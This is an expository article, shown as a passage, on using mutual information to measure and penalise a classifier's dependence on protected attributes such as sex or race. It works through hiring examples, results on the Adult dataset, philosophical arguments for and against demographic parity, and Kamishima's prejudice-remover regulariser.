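# Mutual information as a fairness criterion: making model outcomes independent of protected attributes

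## Protected attributes, statistical independence and mutual information

Mutual information, a quantity from information theory, measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Researchers in algorithmic fairness use it to measure how strongly a model's decisions depend on a characteristic such as sex or race. It is zero exactly when the decisions and the characteristic are statistically independent, meaning that the decisions come out in the same proportions in every group. Since the early 2010s, researchers have built methods that train models to reduce it towards zero.

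The models are mostly classifiers, which learn from past cases to sort new ones. A classifier might separate loan applicants who will probably repay from those who will probably default. A protected attribute is a characteristic on which such decisions should not unfairly depend. Law and custom determine which characteristics are protected, and United States law lists race, sex, religion and disability status, among others. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan warn in the textbook chapter *Classification* that the choice of protected attributes affects everything that follows, because it determines which groups an analysis compares and so which disparities it can find.

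### A hiring example

A firm has 1,000 applicants, 500 from group A and 500 from group B. Group membership is the protected attribute, S. Everything else the firm knows about a person, such as schooling, past jobs and address, makes up the features, X. The model learns to predict a recorded outcome, Y, which here is whether a person passes a work trial. Because Y is the recorded result, it also reflects any harshness in how supervisors marked group B. The model computes a score, R, from the features, and the firm selects everyone whose score clears a threshold. This yes-or-no decision is Ŷ.

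Suppose the firm selects 300 people from group A and 200 from group B. The selection rates are 60% and 40%, and the parity gap is the difference between them, 20 percentage points. The gap is easy to interpret, but it compares two groups on a yes-or-no decision. Mutual information also works for more than two groups, and for scores as well as decisions.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. For the protected attribute it is

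H(S) = −Σ P(s) log₂ P(s),

where the sum runs over the groups and P(s) is each group's share of the applicants. Two groups of equal size give 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If 900 applicants came from group A and 100 from group B, the entropy would fall to 0.47 bits, since anyone guessing "A" would usually be right. Natural logarithms give the same quantity in nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

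Mutual information is the part of that uncertainty which the decision removes:

I(Ŷ;S) = H(S) − H(S|Ŷ).

The last term, the conditional entropy, is the average uncertainty about a person's group that remains once the decision is known. In the hiring example, an observer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. Of the 500 people selected, 300 belong to group A, so for a selected person the probability is 60% for A and 40% for B. The remaining uncertainty is −0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4, or 0.442 + 0.529 = 0.971 bits. Of the 500 people rejected, 40% belong to A and 60% to B, which leaves the same 0.971 bits. The mutual information is therefore 1 − 0.971 = 0.029 bits.

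An equivalent formula compares the table of results with the table that independence would produce:

I(Ŷ;S) = Σ P(ŷ,s) log₂ [ P(ŷ,s) / (P(ŷ)P(s)) ].

Selected members of A make up 0.3 of all applicants, rejected members of A 0.2, selected members of B 0.2 and rejected members of B 0.3. Under independence, each share would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The two larger shares contribute 2 × 0.3 × log₂ 1.2 = 0.158 bits and the two smaller ones 2 × 0.2 × log₂ 0.8 = −0.129 bits, so the mutual information is again 0.029 bits.

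That is a small number for a gap of 20 points, and readers used to percentages can easily misjudge it. Mutual information shrinks roughly with the square of the gap. Selection rates of 55% and 45% halve the gap but reduce the mutual information to about 0.007 bits, a quarter of its previous value.

Some papers normalise mutual information by entropy to get a number between 0 and 1. *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer* (Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, 2012) uses I(Ŷ;S)/√(H(Ŷ)H(S)). *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification* (Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan, 2020) divides by H(S) alone, so 1 means that the group can be inferred with certainty from the model's output. In the hiring example, both entropies equal 1 bit and both versions give 0.029. The two versions differ when selection is rare. If the firm selected 6% of group A and 4% of group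 B, the mutual information would be 0.0015 bits, and the first version would give 0.0029 and the second 0.0015. Normalised figures from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same divisor.

### Why zero means equal selection rates

If both groups had a selection rate of 50%, every cell of the table would hold 0.25, every ratio in the second formula would be 1, and every logarithm would be zero, so the mutual information would be zero. The ratios are also 1 at any other shared rate. Conversely, zero mutual information implies equal selection rates. The entropy of a yes-or-no decision is a strictly concave function of the selection rate, so the entropy at the overall rate is higher than the average of the two groups' entropies unless the groups have the same rate. The difference is H(Ŷ) − H(Ŷ|S), which is another way to write the mutual information.

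*INFOFAIR* (Kang, Xie and colleagues, 2021) states this equivalence as a lemma and extends it to multiple attributes. In its example, men and women receive job offers at equal rates, and so do two racial groups, but the rates differ across the four combinations of sex and race. Treating sex and race as a single attribute S with four values reveals the difference. If the mutual information between the outcome and this combined attribute is zero, it is also zero for sex and race separately.

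For two groups and a yes-or-no decision, mutual information is zero exactly when the parity gap and the correlation coefficient are zero. Scores, however, can depend on group even when their correlation with it is zero. For example, a second firm's model might give scores of 30, 50 or 70. In group A, 10% of applicants score 30, 80% score 50 and 10% score 70. In group B the shares are 40%, 20% and 40%. Both groups average 50, so the correlation between score and group is zero. But a threshold of 60 selects 10% of group A and 40% of group B. The mutual information I(R;S) is 0.28 bits, nearly ten times the figure for the first firm.

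Correlation detects only linear dependence, here a difference in averages, while mutual information responds to any difference between the two groups' score distributions. Steinberg and colleagues tested this on 1,000 simulated cases. Their normalised measure was 0.082 when the groups' scores differed in spread and −0.003 when the groups did not differ (the true value cannot be negative, and the minus sign is an estimation error). *Classification* points out that if a score is fully independent of S, any single threshold applied to it yields equal selection rates. Separate thresholds for each group can make the rates unequal.

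### Conditional mutual information and the three criteria

Sometimes the comparison of interest is between people who are alike in some respect C, such as education. Conditional mutual information measures the dependence within each level of C and averages the results, weighting each level by its share of the population:

I(Ŷ;S|C) = Σ P(c) I(Ŷ;S|C=c) = H(Ŷ|C) − H(Ŷ|S,C).

Suppose that all 1,000 applicants in the hiring example took the work trial, with these results.

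| Group | Work trial (Y) | Applicants | Selected | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Passed | 400 | 280 | 120 |
| A | Failed | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| B | Passed | 200 | 140 | 60 |
| B | Failed | 300 | 60 | 240 |

The firm again selects 300 people from A and 200 from B. In both groups, it selects 70% of those who passed the trial and 20% of those who failed, so I(Ŷ;S|Y) is zero, while I(Ŷ;S) is 0.029 bits. The base rate, the share of people whose recorded outcome is positive, is 80% in A and 40% in B.

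Conditioning on the true label can also increase mutual information. *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition* (2024) describes a model that approves members of one group whose true label is positive and members of the other whose true label is negative. If the groups are the same size and half of each has a positive label, the model approves 50% of each group and the mutual information is zero. But the label and the decision together determine the group, so the conditional mutual information is one bit.

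Researchers have proposed dozens of statistical fairness criteria. *Classification* reduces them to essentially three, and each has a short form in this notation.

Independence, also called demographic parity, requires I(Ŷ;S) = 0, which means that selection rates must be equal across groups. The hiring example does not meet this requirement, because its mutual information is 0.029 bits.

Separation, or equalised odds, requires I(Ŷ;S|Y) = 0. Among people with the same recorded outcome, each group must have the same selection rate, so false acceptance and false rejection rates are also the same across groups. The example meets this condition exactly.

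Sufficiency requires I(Y;S|Ŷ) = 0, where Y is the recorded outcome and Ŷ is the decision. Among people who received the same decision, the same share of each group must have a positive outcome. In the example, 93% of those selected from group A passed the trial, against 70% of those selected from group B. Among those rejected, the figures are 60% and 20%. The conditional mutual information is 0.095 bits.

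All three have versions for scores, with R in place of Ŷ. The notation turns a yes-or-no test into a quantity that a model can satisfy more or less well, and current theory still relies on it: *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) measures a predictor's usefulness by its mutual information with Y and its violation of separation by the conditional form above. It also makes the links between the criteria explicit. *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria* (2021) derives the identity

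I(R;S|Y) = I(R;S) − I(Y;R) + I(Y;R|S),

in which the violation of separation equals the violation of independence, minus the information the score carries about the outcome, plus the information it carries about the outcome within groups. A change to one term moves the others, and where base rates differ the three criteria generally cannot all hold at once.

### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

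If a firm leaves S out of the data and its model reads only X, the model satisfies I(Ŷ;S|X) = 0, so group membership makes no difference between people with identical features. *Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification* (Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, 2017) shows that I(Ŷ;S) can still be above zero, because the decision and the group can both depend on the same feature.

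Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B live in the north of a city, and the model selects exactly those people. It does not use S, but it selects 300 people from A and 200 from B, so the mutual information is again 0.029 bits. The address is a proxy, a feature that carries information about the protected attribute. Researchers call the result a red-lining effect, after the red lines that once marked out minority neighbourhoods on maps. Kamishima and colleagues mention a case from online advertising, where searches for first names more common among people of African descent brought up more advertisements hinting at arrest records. The system optimised for clicks, and nobody had given it any information about race.

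Removing the obvious proxies may not help much either, since many weak proxies can be combined to predict a person's group. A feature that 60% of one group and 40% of the other have lets an observer guess a person's group correctly 60% of the time. With 25 such features, unrelated to one another within each group, a majority vote among them is right about 85% of the time, and with 101 about 98%. *Classification* gives the real example of browsing history, where a person's sex is hard to infer from a visit to one website but much easier to infer from a long list of visits. If S helps to predict Y, a model trained without S tends to reconstruct it from the remaining features.

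In *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, however, Höltgen and Oliver (2025) find both in theory and on several datasets that leaving S out can narrow the parity gap with almost no loss of accuracy, though they do not show that it closes the gap. They argue that anyone who includes sex in a predictive model should clearly justify doing so, and they have in mind an Austrian algorithm for allocating job training that took gender as an input.

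### The Adult data

Much of the evidence in this field comes from one dataset, *Adult* (UCI Machine Learning Repository, 1996). It holds 48,842 records from a 1994 US census source, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Its 14 features include sex, race and "relationship". Because the values of "relationship" include "Husband" and "Wife", deleting the sex column removes very little information about sex.

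Calders and Verwer used these data in *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification* (2010). About 30% of the men and 11% of the women belong to the high-income class, a parity gap of 0.19 in the recorded outcomes. Women make up a third of the records, so the mutual information between sex and income class is roughly 0.035 bits, close to the value in the hiring example. Calders and Verwer trained a naive Bayes classifier, which treats the features as independent of one another once the outcome is given. Kamishima and colleagues report that the gap rose to 0.34 in this classifier's predictions and was still 0.28 when sex was removed from the training data.

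The model therefore made the disparity larger than it was in the data, and deletion undid less than half of the increase. Kamishima and colleagues attribute the increase to learning methods fitting simple patterns, which tends to make a model ignore exceptions such as the few high-earning women in the records. Thresholds can also widen a disparity. Höltgen and Oliver show that a model whose probabilities are correct on average in each group can still produce a parity gap wider than the difference in base rates. If every applicant in group A had a 60% chance of passing the trial and every applicant in group B had a 40% chance, the base rates would differ by 20 points, but a cut-off at 50% would select all of A and none of B.

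Kamishima and colleagues reran the comparison on 16,281 of the records and added logistic regression, a standard method that weights all the features jointly. This helps show how much of the jump is due to naive Bayes in particular.

| Model | Sex in the data | Accuracy | Parity gap | Normalised mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | Yes | 82.2% | 0.332 | 0.112 |
| Naive Bayes | No | 82.6% | 0.267 | 0.072 |
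| Logistic regression | Yes | 85.1% | 0.189 | 0.052 |
| Logistic regression | No | 85.0% | 0.184 | 0.049 |

Logistic regression roughly reproduced the gap in the data without widening it. Naive Bayes probably fares worse because it counts overlapping features, such as marital status and relationship, as separate evidence. Removing sex did not eliminate the gap in either method, and it changed almost nothing in the more accurate one.

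Results on *Adult* still need some care, because they depend on its income threshold of $50,000. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) counted more than 300 fairness papers that used the dataset, traced it to the 1994 Current Population Survey and rebuilt it with the actual incomes restored. The threshold was at the 76th percentile of incomes overall, but at the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women, so a model can be right about most women by predicting a low income for nearly all of them. A plain logistic regression is 92.7% accurate on women and 85% accurate overall, whereas models often do worse on historically disadvantaged groups. When Ding and colleagues moved the threshold to around $25,000, near the median income of the time, equalising selection rates reduced accuracy much more than it did at $50,000.

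## Reasons for making outcomes independent of group membership

The firm in the hiring example can check independence using only its decisions and its applicants' groups, without the recorded outcomes that separation and sufficiency require. Supporters of independence see this as an advantage wherever past discrimination may have distorted those records.

### When the records are biased

Suppose that 400 of the 500 applicants in each group can do the job, but the supervisors who marked the work trial failed 200 capable people from group B. The records then contain 400 passes in A and 200 in B, as in the earlier table. In each group, the model selects 70% of the applicants recorded as passing and 20% of those recorded as failing, so it satisfies separation.

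If the model selects capable and incapable people at the same rate among B's recorded fails, it selects 140 + 40 = 180 of B's 400 capable applicants, compared with 280 of 400 in A. A capable applicant therefore has a 70% chance of selection in A and 45% in B, and no test of separation that relies on the records will detect the difference.

When two groups are equally capable, a parity gap indicates that the model treats equally capable people differently. A model that selected 70% of the capable people in each group and 20% of the others would select 300 people from A and 300 from B, leaving no gap.

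Kamishima and colleagues use the term "negative legacy" for unfair sampling or labelling in the training data. If a bank refused credit to minority applicants without assessing them, it will have few records of how such people repay. If it also rejected minority applicants it should have approved, their records will have the wrong labels. Wrong labels are hard to detect and correct without other evidence, such as a small set of fairly labelled cases.

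Kamishima and colleagues distinguish three causes of unfairness, including negative legacy and underestimation. Underestimation arises because training data are finite. A model that has not yet converged can make more unequal decisions than the data it learned from, even though nobody intended this. They measure underestimation by the Hellinger distance, which is zero when the predictions reproduce the share of each combination of group and outcome in the data. The distance is positive whether the model widens or narrows the gap between groups. The hiring model narrows a 40-point gap in the records to 20 points, and its Hellinger distance from the records is still 0.11.

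The remaining cause is prejudice, which in their usage means statistical dependence on S and implies nothing about anyone's attitudes. It takes three forms:

- Direct prejudice occurs when the model uses S itself.
- Indirect prejudice occurs when the decision depends statistically on S, whether or not the model uses it. Their index of indirect prejudice is the mutual information I(Ŷ;S).
- Latent prejudice occurs when the features depend on S, even if the decision does not. For example, a firm might hold a test score unrelated to group and an address related to it, and select on the test score alone. Using the address in training might still break a regulation, though Kamishima and colleagues note that laws rarely demand the removal of latent prejudice.

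Their own method penalises indirect prejudice but leaves the labels as they are, which limits what independence can do about biased records. A penalty could raise the number selected from group B from 200 to 300, but the firm would still not know which of the 300 people in B recorded as fails were capable. Independence prevents an error that applies to a whole group from affecting selection rates, but it does not correct the ranking of people within that group.

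### When proxies do the work of the protected attribute

A rule that bans only the direct use of S leaves a firm free to select by address, as in the earlier example. The people from group B who lose out are just as badly off as if the model had used their group directly. A firm that wanted to discriminate could even select by address on purpose.

In *Wrong side of the tracks*, DeDeo (2014) argued that the problem is worse with large datasets, because people often use them to make predictions without a strong causal theory. Without such a theory, the firm cannot tell whether an address predicts performance because of a long commute or because it stands in for race. DeDeo proposed using information theory to degrade the predictions until they no longer correlate with the protected variables, while losing as little accuracy as possible. Monnier, George and colleagues take a similar approach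 in *MIFair*, defining group fairness as statistical independence and building on Kamishima's penalty.

The proxy argument is convincing against relying on deleting the protected attribute S, but it does not show that all dependence on S should be removed. Years of relevant experience may differ between two groups, and so carry information about S, but they may also bear directly on the job. Requiring I(Ŷ;S) to be zero treats experience the same way as address. To justify this requirement, supporters must assume something about how real qualifications are distributed across the groups.

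### Friedler's three spaces

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, set out what that assumption has to be. They separate three things that discussions of fairness tend to merge. The construct space contains the qualities on which a decision-maker would ideally base the decision. The observed space contains the measurements that stand in for those qualities, and the decision space contains the outcomes. Their examples include these:

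| Prediction | Quality to be judged | Available measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Employee productivity | Knowledge of the job | Years of experience |
| Performance in college | Intelligence | IQ |
| Reoffending | Propensity to commit crime | Family history of crime |

In each space, the distance between two people is small when they are alike in the relevant respects. Friedler and colleagues use these distances to state two rival assumptions precisely.

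The "what you see is what you get" assumption holds that, for any two people, the distance between them in the observed space (their recorded features) differs from the distance in the construct space (the qualities those features are meant to measure) by no more than a small amount ε. Under this assumption, if the records show that group A is better qualified, then group A is in fact better qualified.

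The "we're all equal" assumption holds that every group has nearly the same distribution in the construct space, the space of the qualities themselves. Friedler and colleagues define "nearly the same" as a Wasserstein distance below ε between every pair of groups. This distance is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the members of one group to reproduce the distribution of the other.

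The Wasserstein distance also applies to decisions. If "yes" and "no" are one unit apart, the distance between two groups' decisions equals the parity gap, so it is zero when decisions are independent of group membership. The firm's selection rates of 60% and 40% are 0.2 apart, because the firm would have to change the decision for 20% of one group to match the other group's rate.

Friedler and colleagues call a process non-discriminatory if, between the construct space and the decision space, it does not distort the distances between groups much more than the distances within them. They measure this by the ratio

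group skew = between-group distortion / within-group distortion.

Their theorem states that under "we're all equal", a procedure that gives groups similar outcomes guarantees low group skew. If the groups start no more than ε apart and their decisions end no more than ε′ apart, the distance between them changes by at most the larger of the two numbers. The within-group distortion is at least δ, a small amount of random noise that they add to avoid dividing by zero, so the group skew is at most max(ε, ε′)/δ. The proof does not depend on how the firm measured its applicants, so the guarantee holds however biased the measurements are.

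Biased measurement alone, however, does not justify independence. Suppose that 80% of group A and 60% of group B could do the job, but the records show 80% and 40%. Half of the recorded difference is real. Equal selection rates would remove the real difference along with the measurement error, which would discriminate against group A under Friedler and colleagues' definition.

Under the "what you see is what you get" assumption, they recommend a different procedure, which gives similar decisions to people with similar measurements. Enforcing equal group outcomes would then be unfair in their sense, because it would give different decisions to people who really are alike. Even the recommended procedure cannot be perfect when the decision is yes or no, since some nearly identical applicants will always get different answers.

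It is hard to establish which assumption is true because nobody can observe the construct space, but there is some evidence about the measurements. Friedler and colleagues cite research finding that verbal questions on the SAT, a US college admissions test, work differently for African-American test-takers, which casts doubt on the scores as a measure of their ability. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) builds on the framework and argues that the same aptitude can show up as different measurable conditions in men and women. For instance, a woman might have gaps in her work history while an equally capable man has none. Findings like these are evidence against "what you see is what you get", but they do not show that the groups are equal.

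"We're all equal" can also mean that the groups may differ, but decision-makers should treat them as if they did not, because the differences come from things outside people's control, such as the quality of the neighbourhood school. Friedler and colleagues use a single axiom for both readings, since the mathematics is the same. They find that this axiom underlies most early work on narrowing parity gaps, including an early version of Kamishima's method, as well as the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that compares groups' selection rates.

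### Unequal life chances

The two readings need different support because one is a factual claim about what people can do now and the other is a moral claim about which differences should count. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2021) separates them by adding an earlier stage, people's innate potential. People's lives turn this potential into realised abilities, which make up the construct space in this account. An employer then measures those abilities through CVs and interviews.

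Differences between groups can arise when people develop their abilities or when those abilities are measured. Measurement bias occurs when a CV understates what members of one group can do. Life's bias, as Hertweck and colleagues call it, occurs earlier, when circumstances lead people with equal potential to develop unequal abilities. In their hiring example, two groups have the same average potential for sales work, but one has less money, so its members are more likely to take odd jobs instead of unpaid internships. By the time they apply, they are less qualified on average, and accurate CVs will reflect that difference.

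Read literally, Friedler and colleagues' framework does not support independence in that situation, because the groups' realised abilities differ. Hertweck and colleagues summarise the framework as requiring independence if and only if measurement is biased and the groups have equal realised abilities. They add that the framework uses "fairness" and "non-discrimination" as names for mathematical properties, so the rule still needs a moral justification.

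The proposed reason is responsibility. People do not control how a biased test measures them, so it is unfair to make them bear the consequences. But they do not control the family or neighbourhood they were born into either. If lack of control is a reason to correct decisions for measurement bias, it seems an equally good reason to correct them for life's bias.

Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, gives an example that involves both measurement bias and life's bias. A bank finds that women have been less likely than men to have a record of repaying their loans. Binns notes a gap of 11 percentage points in a widely used German credit dataset. The bank investigates and finds that clerks allowed men more time to repay, and that women were more often single parents with unpredictable expenses. Hertweck and colleagues treat the clerks' leniency as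 measurement bias, since it gave equally reliable men and women different credit histories. The burden of single parenthood is life's bias, since it actually made repayment harder.

If the bank concludes that unjust structures account for the whole difference, it has a reason to approve men and women at equal rates. Binns points out that the same conclusion equally supports adjusting women's records for the disadvantages the bank has identified, then treating people with similar adjusted records alike. In a similar example about college admissions, a student from a disadvantaged group who scored 1500 on the SAT is treated as similar to a student outside that group who scored 1600.

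When injustice explains only part of the difference, an adjustment can remove just that part, whereas independence removes the whole gap. Binns accepts that full parity may be the simplest workable assumption in some settings. It is also easier to implement, because nobody has to estimate how many points a disadvantage is worth. But if the bank found that the difference came entirely from choices people are responsible for, Binns would have it use the unadjusted records, or require only that a given score correspond to the same chance of repayment for men and women.

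Hertweck and colleagues also limit their argument, because not every effect of upbringing is unjust. Luck egalitarians hold that inequalities are unjust when people are not responsible for them. The philosopher John Rawls accepted some inequalities that reflect native talent and motivation, provided that social class at birth does not influence them and that institutions work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. On another view, it is never unjust for parents to give their children an advantage by reading them bedtime stories, even if this is more common in some cultures than in others.

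Supporters of independence have a good argument against attributing group differences simply to choice. Individuals with the same potential may choose differently, but it would be odd for a whole group to choose differently from another group of equal potential unless something outside its members' control influenced them. This argument works only if the groups do have equal potential and the influence is unjust.

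Hertweck and colleagues conclude that independence should be enforced if and only if the groups have equal innate potential and there is either measurement bias or unjust life's bias. This rule is probably the best general statement of the case for independence. They then test it on two invented cases, both without measurement bias.

### A congenital disease

In the first case, all children would normally have the same risk of a painful congenital disorder that greatly shortens life, but exposure to certain pollutants during pregnancy raises it. Because of job discrimination, mothers in a "green" group are poorer and more often live near the factories that emit these pollutants, so their children have the disorder more often than children in the "orange" group. The groups have equal potential and the difference is plainly unjust, so the rule requires independence.

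An expensive treatment during pregnancy prevents the disorder but gives the child recurrent migraines later in life. A model predicts with perfect accuracy which children will have the disorder, and doctors treat only those. They therefore treat more green patients than orange ones, so treatment is not independent of group membership.

Suppose there are 1,000 pregnancies in each group, with 20 affected children in the green group and 10 in the orange group. To equalise the treatment rates, the doctors could leave ten affected green children untreated, treat ten healthy orange children and give them migraines, or combine the two. Each option involves at least ten wrong decisions and helps no one. With the perfect model, each patient gets the best decision for them, so nobody has grounds for complaint.

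Hertweck and colleagues call this argument very robust, and it does refute the general rule. It does not trade one person's loss against another's gain, so someone who rejects utilitarianism can accept it too. But it depends on a combination that is rare in practice: a perfect predictor, enough treatment for everyone who needs it, and a treatment that harms everyone else. In hiring, for example, most rejected applicants would have liked the job, and some would have done it well.

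Hertweck and colleagues answer that many of the goods in fairness debates are not good for everyone. A student may be worse off at a university that is too demanding, and a prisoner who reoffends on parole may return to prison with a worse record. This makes the case somewhat more widely relevant. But real predictors of academic success or reoffending make mistakes, and the people they wrongly reject do have a complaint. The case shows that past injustice is not always enough to justify independence, but it doesn't settle whether injustice is enough when a good is scarce and predictions are fallible.

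### Rescue drones

In the opposite case, a model decides where to send rescue drones after a flood to save as many lives as possible. A drone is more likely to save someone in the densely populated city than in the suburbs, so most drones go to the city. The orange group lives mainly in the city and the green group mainly in the suburbs, so an orange person is, say, ten times as likely to be rescued as a green person.

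Hertweck and colleagues stipulate that the groups came to live apart over time because each has a mild, innate preference for living near its own members, and that no injustice was involved. They still find the result unfair, because everyone needs rescue equally and nobody deserves a lower chance of survival for living in a less crowded place. If they are right, independence can be required even when the rule's conditions do not hold.

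They concede that this case is weaker than the disease case. Sending drones to the suburbs leads to more deaths overall, and they conclude that the best policy would move towards independence without fully reaching it.

The case also may not support independence at all. The disadvantage comes from living in the suburbs, and orange people who live there suffer it too. If both groups were spread across the city and the suburbs in the same proportions, the mutual information between rescue and group would be zero, yet people in the suburbs would still be left to drown far more often. The complaint therefore seems to be about unequal chances between places, with group membership as a proxy for place. Someone who thinks that group inequality in survival is bad in itself, perhaps because of how it would affect relations between the groups, can reject this reading, and the case as described does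 not settle which view is right.

### Whether independence is only a new name

Participants in an online forum discussion of fairness in machine learning objected to requiring independence. One argued that independence is a well-defined statistical concept that researchers have merely renamed "fairness", a flexible and politically charged word. On this view, enforcing independence when group and outcome really are related means ignoring true information, and a lender should instead first build the most accurate model it can and then, if society wants more loans to go to some group, subsidise them openly.

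The objection is right that the definition has no moral force of its own, and the disease case shows how far independence and fairness can diverge. But the objection depends on the recorded outcome being accurate. In the hiring example, a model that predicted the work trial perfectly would also reproduce the supervisors' harshness towards group B. An open subsidy would not correct that error unless someone had already recognised it.

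The post that started the discussion proposed a middle position, which was to name a few permitted variables, such as income, and require that race make no further difference once these are known. This requirement can be written as I(Ŷ;S|C) = 0, where C is the set of permitted variables. A lender could then approve fewer people from a poorer group, provided that approval rates were equal across groups among people with the same income.

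With a long list of permitted variables, this requirement would rule out almost nothing. If the variables C together reveal a person's group S, the decision can add no information about S, so the conditional mutual information is zero whatever the lender decides. A short list avoids that problem, but someone still has to choose what goes on it. If one group earns less because of injustice, permitting income lets that injustice affect who gets a loan.

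## Training a classifier with a mutual information penalty

A firm can make I(Ŷ;S) zero by rejecting every applicant or by drawing lots, but then its decisions no longer predict who will pass the work trial. The practical task is to reduce the dependence on group while losing as little accuracy as possible. One way is to add the mutual information to the training loss, so that training penalises dependence on S as well as wrong predictions.

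### The prejudice remover

Kamishima and colleagues developed this approach for logistic regression in 2012 and called it the prejudice remover. Logistic regression multiplies each of a person's features by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The prejudice remover has a separate set of weights for each group, so the predicted probability that person i has a positive outcome is

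p_i = σ(w_s · x_i), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

and w_s holds the weights for that person's group.

Ordinary training chooses the weights that minimise the logistic loss,

L = −Σ [ y_i ln p_i + (1 − y_i) ln(1 − p_i) ].

If an applicant passes the trial, a predicted probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss and a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30. The prejudice remover instead minimises

L + ηR + (λ/2) Σ ‖w_s‖²,

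where R is the fairness penalty and η is its strength. The last term discourages very large weights, a standard protection against fitting accidents in the training data.

Ideally, R would be the exact mutual information between decision and group. Calculating that requires each group's selection rate among everyone who might apply, which nobody has. Kamishima and colleagues estimate the rates by averaging the predicted probabilities in the training data:

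P̂(1|s) = (1/n_s) Σ p_i over the n_s members of group s,

P̂(1) = (1/n) Σ p_i over all n people.

In a preliminary version they used the predicted probability for the average member of each group, which turned out to be a poor approximation. With the averaged rates, the penalty is

R = Σ { p_i ln[P̂(1|s_i)/P̂(1)] + (1 − p_i) ln[P̂(0|s_i)/P̂(0)] }.

The logarithms are the same for everyone in a group, and the probabilities in a group add up to n_s P̂(1|s). The total is therefore n times the estimated mutual information, in nats.

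Suppose the average predicted probability in the hiring example is 0.6 in group A and 0.4 in group B. Each applicant adds an average of 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 = 0.020 to the penalty, so the 1,000 applicants together add 20.1. With η = 15, this raises the objective by 302. A model that gave everyone a probability of 0.5 would have no penalty and a logistic loss of 693, so the unequal model has the lower total only if its logistic loss is below 391.

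Differentiating R shows how the penalty affects individuals. If p_i rises slightly, R changes at the rate

ln[P̂(1|s_i)/P̂(0|s_i)] − ln[P̂(1)/P̂(0)],

which compares the log-odds of selection in the person's group with the log-odds overall. Here the rate is 0.405 for everyone in group A and −0.405 for everyone in group B. The penalty pulls probabilities down in A and up in B without regard to how strong an applicant is, and only the logistic loss separates strong applicants from weak ones.

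The model needs S as an input because its weights differ by group. Kamishima and colleagues call this use of S direct prejudice, and the model relies on it to reduce what they call indirect prejudice.

### What the penalty did on Adult

Kamishima and colleagues tested the method on the same 16,281 *Adult* records as before, with sex as the protected attribute.

| Penalty strength | Accuracy | Parity gap | Normalised mutual information |
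|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 85.1% | 0.189 | 0.052 |
| η = 5 | 84.2% | 0.143 | 0.042 |
| η = 15 | 80.1% | 0.050 | 0.024 |
| η = 30 | 76.9% | 0.010 | 0.017 |

Compared with no penalty, a penalty of η = 30 reduces the parity gap by 95% and accuracy by eight percentage points. About 76% of people in these data have a low income, so a model that predicted "low" for everyone would be nearly as accurate as the one trained with η = 30.

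The normalised mutual information also falls by much less than the gap, which suggests that the model rarely predicts a high income. If a model predicted a high income for 1% of men and no women, and was right each time, its parity gap would be 0.010, its accuracy 77.0% and its normalised mutual information 0.017. Those figures almost exactly match the last row, so the gap probably closed because the model predicted a high income for hardly anyone.

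Kamishima and colleagues also divide the information that the predictions carry about sex by the information they carry about income, and the results support the same conclusion. Without a penalty, the ratio is 0.21. It improves to 0.16 at η = 15 but worsens to 0.39 at η = 30, because the stronger penalty destroys a larger share of the information about income than of the information about sex.

Calders and Verwer's earlier method did better in the same test, with 81.3% accuracy and a gap of −0.002. It fits a naive Bayes model to each group, then adjusts the assumed share of high earners in each group until the predicted rates match. Kamishima and colleagues accept that their method removes dependence less efficiently, but they argue that it has the advantage of being able to treat features differently according to how closely they are related to S.

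### A test with two features

To demonstrate this advantage, they generated 20,000 artificial records with two features. The first feature, ε, is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The second is ε + 1 in one group and ε − 1 in the other, so it carries the same useful signal plus an offset that depends on S. The outcome is positive when the two features add up to at least zero, which happens for 69% of the first group and 31% of the second.

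Without a penalty, the model gave each feature a weight of about 11.3. With η = 150, the weights were about 55 for the first feature and −53 for the second. Kamishima and colleagues note that the second weight is smaller in absolute value and conclude that the method tends to ignore features that depend on S.

The change of sign matters more, however, than the slight difference between 55 and 53. In the group with the offset of −1, the full score is 55.3ε − 53.0(ε − 1) − 53.6, which simplifies to 2.3ε − 0.6. In the other group it is 56.1ε − 54.1(ε + 1) + 53.6, or 2.0ε − 0.5. The constants cancel the offset, leaving nearly the same function of ε in both groups, so each group has a selection rate of about 40%.

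The model has therefore discounted the part of the second feature that reveals the group, as intended. But the test favours the method, because the first feature contains all of the useful signal without the offset, and real data seldom include such a feature.

Kamishima and colleagues use credit scoring to show why the difference between the methods matters. Calders and Verwer's adjustment would raise the scores of everyone in a disadvantaged group equally, even though some members can repay more easily than others. A mutual information penalty can favour the members who are more able to repay, if the features distinguish them. If everyone in the group is about equally able to repay, the penalty can reduce dependence on the protected attribute only by making the predictions less accurate.

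On the artificial data, the results became unstable when η exceeded 200. Kamishima and colleagues attribute this to local minima, solutions that no small change in the weights can improve even though a better solution exists elsewhere. Logistic loss is convex, so it does not have this problem, but the penalty is not convex in the weights. It is zero whenever the groups' average probabilities match, including when they are all close to 0 or all close to 1. Very different models can therefore have a low penalty, and training may settle on a poor one.

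### Equal probabilities and unequal decisions

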